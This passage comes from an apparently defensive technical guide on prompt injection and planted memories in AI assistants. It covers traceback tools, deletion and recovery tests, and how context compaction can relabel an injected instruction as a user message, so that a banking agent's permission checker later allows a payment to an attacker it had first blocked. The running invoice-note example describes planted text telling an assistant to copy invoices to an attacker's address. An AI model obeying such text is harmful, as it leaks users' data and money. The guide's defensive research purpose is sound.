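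Adding a randomly chosen memory to each question spoiled 14.5% of the answers that had been right and corrected 11.8% of those that had been wrong. The net effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If the same rates held, an assistant that was right 80% of the time would lose 11.6 percentage points and gain 2.4, a net loss of about nine. An assistant that was right 20% of the time would have a net gain of more than six points.

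The rates would probably change, because a model that is usually right may also be harder to disturb. Some of the random memories also contained the answer, and these helped more often. The memories were typically several thousand tokens long, and the study didn't compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. A planted note of 200 tokens would probably change fewer answers.

### Loading fewer memories

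Filtering memories by relevance reduces intrusion but also removes useful memories. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, loading only memories that closely matched the user's question lowered intrusion failures from 50% to zero, but raised failures from 20% to 97% on questions that needed a memory. When another language model chose the memories, intrusion failures fell from 50% to 31%, and failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 19% to 27%. Deference to the user's beliefs barely changed, probably because the memories of those beliefs were on the topic of the question. A planted note can also pass a relevance filter if it is on topic, as the invoice note would be when the user asks about unpaid clients.

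Grouping memories by topic can reduce the harm without leaving any out. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with headings such as "Health" and "Finance". Across seven models, the headings lowered PersistBench's intrusion failures by an average of 8.8 points, and the models used useful memories slightly more often. The wording of each memory did not change, so part of the harm must have come from presenting unrelated facts as one list. Deference to the user's beliefs again stayed near its maximum, at about 95%.

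## Removing dormant text and confirming recovery

A developer who finds the planted invoice note can delete it in seconds, but by then the assistant may have copied its contents into replies, summaries and other notes. Full removal takes four steps:

1. Find the injected text and where it came from.
2. Delete it, along with everything the assistant or its memory system derived from it.
3. Restart the work in a new session from a clean statement of the task.
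4. Rerun the paired test to see whether performance has recovered.

### Tracing an answer back to a passage

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, a developer can search the context for the passages that contributed to it, which is called context traceback. Wang, Zou and colleagues built a tool that does this for long contexts (*TracLLM*, USENIX Security 2025).

TracLLM cuts the context into passages, usually of 100 words each, and sorts them into groups. It scores each group by its contribution to the probability of the answer, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves. The search ends when each remaining group is a single passage. The score draws on three measures: the answer's probability with only that group in the context, the drop when the group is missing, and the average gain from adding the group to others in random order. The last measure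 can detect two passages that mislead the model only in combination.

TracLLM found 77 to 84% of the malicious passages in documents averaging more than 10,000 words, with a malicious instruction inserted five times. At least 94% of the passages it returned were malicious, and it took six to eleven minutes per answer. When the instruction was inserted only once, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious, because it always returns five. A developer should therefore read all five before deleting any.

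In a test with three inserted instructions, deleting the passages TracLLM returned lowered the attack success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less. In a test on a health-records agent with three planted entries among 50 in its memory, one attack's success rate fell from 93% to zero. Wang, Zou and colleagues didn't measure performance on the user's own task after the deletion.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same group, scores each passage by the model's attention to that passage's most important tokens, rather than by changes in the answer's probability. It averages these scores over several random subsets of the passages. By the group's own figures, it takes about 10 seconds, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM, and is more accurate on HotpotQA. If the assistant runs on a closed model, the developer has to trace the answer with an open model instead.

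### Why interference is harder to trace

Both tools look for text that contributed to the observed answer. An obeyed injection stands out because it largely dictates the answer, but text that merely interferes may leave no trace in it. For example, if the invoice note causes the assistant to omit a reference number, no words in the reply can be traced to the note. In Kukreja and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant text did harm mostly by weakening the question's support for the right answer, so its link to any particular wrong answer could be weak.

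In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their own search tool with several attribution methods and noted that attribution scores are less informative when the model doesn't follow an injection but still fails the user's task because of it. Tracing by attention probably has the same problem, since Gupta and Tembey found a much weaker attention shift for injections the model didn't obey.

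A tester who knows the right answer could score it instead, removing one passage at a time to see whether the answer becomes more likely. Confirming a small effect on task success takes hundreds of tasks per suspect passage, so it is practical only for a short list.

PromptLocate avoids the problem because it doesn't use the model's answer. It splits a document where the meaning changes, uses a specially trained detector to find segments that contain injected instructions, and then flags nearby text that doesn't fit the rest of the document. It can therefore find an injection that no model has followed. It is weak at finding false information that contains no instruction. For example, a memory system might rewrite the invoice note as "the user copies invoices to this address", which reads like any other fact about the user.

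Checking memory entries one at a time can also miss an instruction spread over several entries. When Jia and colleagues divided one injection among three product reviews, a standard detector checking each review separately missed 69% of the malicious reviews. PromptLocate, which examines reviews in groups, missed 2%.

### How much deletion can recover

Jia and colleagues also measured whether deletion restores performance on the user's task. They used PromptLocate to clean the contaminated data in AgentDojo, then gave the cleaned data to GPT-4o.

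| Account | Clean task success (%) | With injection (%) | After removal (%) | Attack success before removal (%) | Attack success after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 81 | 80 | 81 | 65 | 0 |
| Travel | 65 | 37 | 63 | 54 | 6 |
| Slack | 90 | 62 | 71 | 92 | 5 |
| Workspace | 68 | 30 | 63 | 23 | 6 |

On the workspace tasks, removal raised task success by 33 points, although the injection had fired in only 23% of cases. Even if every one of those cases went from failure to success, at least ten points of the recovery came from cases where the injection hadn't fired. This assumes that all the scores cover the same mix of tasks, and the model may have partly obeyed the injection in some cases counted as not fired. Even so, this result is the most direct evidence here that deleting unobeyed text can restore performance on ordinary tasks.

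Removal worked less well in the Slack tasks. It nearly eliminated successful attacks, but task success stayed 19 points below the clean score. PromptLocate found only 73% of the injected text in these tasks, and Jia and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the text it missed. If they are right, fragments too incomplete to cause a successful attack could still interfere with the task. That would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that removing part of a misleading text can recover much less than a proportional share of the lost performance.

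GPT-4o never read the deleted text in these runs, so it could not have copied it elsewhere. An assistant that has worked with the text for several sessions needs a wider clean-up.

### Deleting the copies

Copies of the dormant text can be in the assistant's earlier replies, summaries and other memory entries. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) lists other places from which software reads text back into a session, including saved transcripts, sub-agent reports and project instruction files that the agent can edit.

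Searching for details the attacker needs, such as an account number or email address, works better than searching for the original wording, which misses paraphrases. The next step is to read every entry written since the injected text arrived. The original email or web page must also be removed, or the assistant may read it and save it again.

Some methods leave the text where it is or remove it from only one place. The table lists what each one can miss.

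| Method | What can survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore the text | The text itself | A few extra tokens per call |
| Starting a new session | Saved memories and files | Restating the task |
| Clearing old tool results | Replies and notes based on them | Fetching some results again |
| Compaction | Anything the summary repeats | A model call, and lost instructions |
| Reading untrusted text in a separate call | Anything that call returns | An extra call, and lost detail |
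| Recording the source of each memory | Entries written without a record | Changes to every program that writes memories |

Telling the model to ignore the text is the easiest option, but the evidence for it is mixed. It helped when Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, but the warning that Kariyappa and Suh tested on AgentDojo barely raised Gemma's task success. Both this instruction and showing the text as an image leave the text in the context. Masking attention heads requires access to the model's internals.

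Starting a new session takes little effort and removes the whole conversation, but a planted memory carries over into the new session. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o did better with a fresh start.

With isolation, one model call reads the email and passes on only what the main assistant needs, such as the amount and due date of an invoice. But if that call returns a free-text summary, the summary can include the injection. None of the studies here measured how much isolation helps ordinary task performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the division of work between agents with separate contexts to future research.

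### Results for clearing old tool results

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in 2025 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that clearing old tool calls and results improved performance by 29% on a set of search tasks. Adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84%.

These are the developer's own figures from internal tests, none of which involved injected text. In the 100-turn test, clearing also let the agent finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the context limit, so the gain might be smaller for an assistant that never reaches the limit.

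In an independent comparison, Salle and colleagues tested five ways of shortening the context on long research and programming tasks, with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No method did better than having the model summarise its own work, and clearing old tool results before summarising made little difference. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Salle and colleagues compared clearing with another form of context management, not with an untouched history. They also ran few tasks, so they could have missed a small benefit.

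Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation recommends clearing old tool results for agents that use tools heavily and no longer need those results. The record of each call stays in the context, and Anthropic describes the cleared results as ones the agent can fetch again. If a cleared result was a poisoned email, the agent could fetch the injected text again. Fei and colleagues tested agents whose summaries had dropped the attacker's account number but whose permissions still allowed the payment. In 26 of 80 runs, the agent paid the attacker, each time after rereading the poisoned item.

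Saving the full history to a file before shortening the context creates a similar risk, because the agent can open the file and read the injection. Salle and colleagues found no performance benefit from such files.

### Results for compaction

Compaction may help or harm, depending on the model and the task. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 168 tasks in simulated apps. The model completed 84.1% of them with its full history and 76.8% with a standard form of compaction. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts fell from 78.6% to 64.3%.

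Very small models can benefit from compaction. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own software, reports that a model with 1.2 billion parameters answered questions about past sessions better from a compacted history than from the full one. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with million-token windows whose contexts filled often enough to test.

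Compaction can also drop instructions the assistant should follow. In the programming tasks used by Salle and colleagues, the prompt contained three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one of them on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that firmer wording in users' instructions did little to prevent such losses. A developer who uses compaction to clean a context should therefore add the operator's rules back word for word afterwards.

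### How a summary turns an injection into a fact

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can only lose more of the original information. But the model that writes the summary also adds its own conclusions. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps.

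In one of Min and Chen's examples, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles that the friend had requested. The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Of the 35 failed runs they analysed, 29 failed because the agent acted on an entry in a summary. Tool results supported only four of those entries. None of these runs involved an attacker, but an agent can act on an injected claim in the same way once it is in a summary.

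Fei and colleagues traced this process in a banking agent that used Progent, software that determines which actions to allow based on the user's request. The user asked about spending in March, and the agent read a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment. The conversation was then compacted, and the summary recorded the blocked payment as unfinished work. On the next request, Progent treated the summary as the user's own words and allowed the payment.

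This happens because the software adds the summary to the context as a user message, as it did in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An instruction that arrived in a tool result can then look like something the user said.

How a summary labels the text makes a large difference. When a summary kept the attacker's details and called them suspicious or something similar, Progent's new permissions named the attacker in 7 of 230 cases, compared with 349 of 536 when it kept them without such a label. The two groups of summaries also differed in other ways, so Fei and colleagues added one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries. This lowered the rate from 61% to 39%.

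More capable models often label injected instructions, but they rarely label false information written as ordinary data. In one test, the user had named the account for paying rent, and a planted notice gave a different one. After a frontier model compacted the context, the permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. Permissions based only on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

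These experiments measured permissions and attacks, not damage to unrelated tasks. But they show why a developer shouldn't clean a context by asking the assistant to summarise it, at least without checking each claim in the summary against its source.

### Recording where each memory came from

Min and Chen automated such a comparison. Their software deletes any summary entry that has no source in a tool result or the previous summary. They report that it raised the share of tasks completed in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, though the smallest gain amounts to two tasks out of 95. The software would not remove the invoice note, because the malicious email is itself a tool result. Removing injected text requires knowing who wrote the source.

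Fei and colleagues' software records which messages came from the user by attaching a cryptographic code to each one on arrival. It carries these messages through compaction unchanged, and Progent then reads only the verified ones. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action succeeded. However, the agent still read the full summary, so any dormant text in it could interfere with other work.

A memory store could keep similar records. Each entry would list the message or tool result it came from, the session, and any older entries used to write it. The developer could then trace every entry derived from the malicious email. If an entry draws on one malicious email and nine genuine ones, the software can rewrite it from the nine instead of deleting it.

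The source records have to exist before the attack, and the software must update them whenever it merges or rewrites notes. Without them, the developer may have to restore a backup from before the email arrived and lose the useful memories saved since. None of the studies here measures how much source records help an assistant recover from a planted memory, so the argument for keeping them is based on how memory systems copy text.

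### Restarting the task

The new session should begin with the operator's full system prompt and a statement of the task written from the user's own messages. If the work is half finished, the developer should get its current state directly from the accounts or files, after checking that the assistant hasn't written the injected claims into them. Before letting the assistant continue, the developer can log the complete context and search it for the attacker's details.

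### A claim that influence survives removal

An informal report submitted to the forum LessWrong claims that retrieved text can keep influencing a model after it has left the context. The author had a model reconstruct a scene from a story, then gave it a document containing a "dormant seed". After a pause, the author repeated the original prompt without the document and noticed changes in the model's tone, what it refused, and the constraints it followed.

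The report gives no scores or sample sizes and describes no control in which the system read a harmless document instead. Its author acknowledges that the retrieval software or the scoring could explain the results. The forum's automated filter rejected the post for relying on AI-written text, which is a reason for caution but not proof that the observation is wrong. There is no known replication.

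Reading a document doesn't change a deployed model's parameters. If the model is stateless, the influence needs some surviving route, such as an earlier reply, a summary or a saved memory. A tester can look for one as follows:

1. Log the complete input before and after the exposure, including the system prompt and anything the software retrieved.
2. Compare the two. Any difference is a possible route, so remove it and repeat the test.
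3. If the inputs are identical, run each many times with the same model version and settings, because outputs vary by chance.
4. Repeat the procedure with a harmless document, to see whether the changes depend on the seed.

A local model gives a cleaner test than a hosted one, because a hosted model's provider may add text or update the model without the tester knowing. With a local model, the tester should also restart the server, in case a fault has left part of the earlier conversation in its cache. If restarting the server or removing a saved note eliminates the difference in behaviour, the tester has found how the earlier text was still reaching the model. A difference that remains with identical inputs and an empty cache would be surprising enough to need independent replication.

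### A worked removal

Suppose an assistant has saved the invoice note and used it for several weeks. The figures in this example are invented. The developer prepares 400 tasks about trains and calendars and gives the assistant no tool for sending mail, so it can't carry out the note's instruction.

A search for the email's wording finds the original note, and a search for the attacker's address finds two more entries, a client list and a session summary. Both searches miss a fourth entry because it contains neither the wording nor the address, but it can be found through the source records. This entry describes the user as liking an outside accounts team to receive copies of invoices.

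The developer tests the store at each stage of the clean-up. For comparison, they build a clean store from an old backup and the harmless notes saved since. To check whether a shorter context alone improves the scores, they also test the poisoned store after deleting four harmless notes with the same total length as the four bad ones. Every run starts in a new session.

| Memory store | Runs with planted text in context (%) | Task success (%) | Replies with the required reference number (%) |
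|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | 0 | 82.0 | 97 |
| Before removal | 70 | 74.0 | 88 |
| Four harmless notes deleted | 70 | 74.5 | 88 |
| Original note deleted | 52 | 77.0 | 92 |
| Original and three derived notes deleted | 0 | 81.5 | 97 |

Deleting the original note recovers three of the eight lost points. Of the 400 tasks, 26 pass only after the deletion and 14 only before it. This gives a McNemar statistic of 12² / 40 = 3.6, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A simple explanation for the partial recovery is that derived notes still reach the context in 52% of runs, as the log shows. A developer who didn't check the log might conclude instead that the original note had done little harm, or that its influence persisted after deletion.

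Deleting those notes recovered another 4.5 points. This time 29 tasks passed only after the deletion and 11 only before it, which gives a statistic of 8.1. Deleting harmless notes gained only half a point, so the shorter context can't explain much of the recovery.

The cleaned store still scores half a point below the clean one. If the two disagree on 10% of tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 2.6. The developer decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to four points, so the store passes. With a limit of two points, the same result would be inconclusive. The store would then need about 1,700 test tasks to pass, if the measured loss stayed at half a point.
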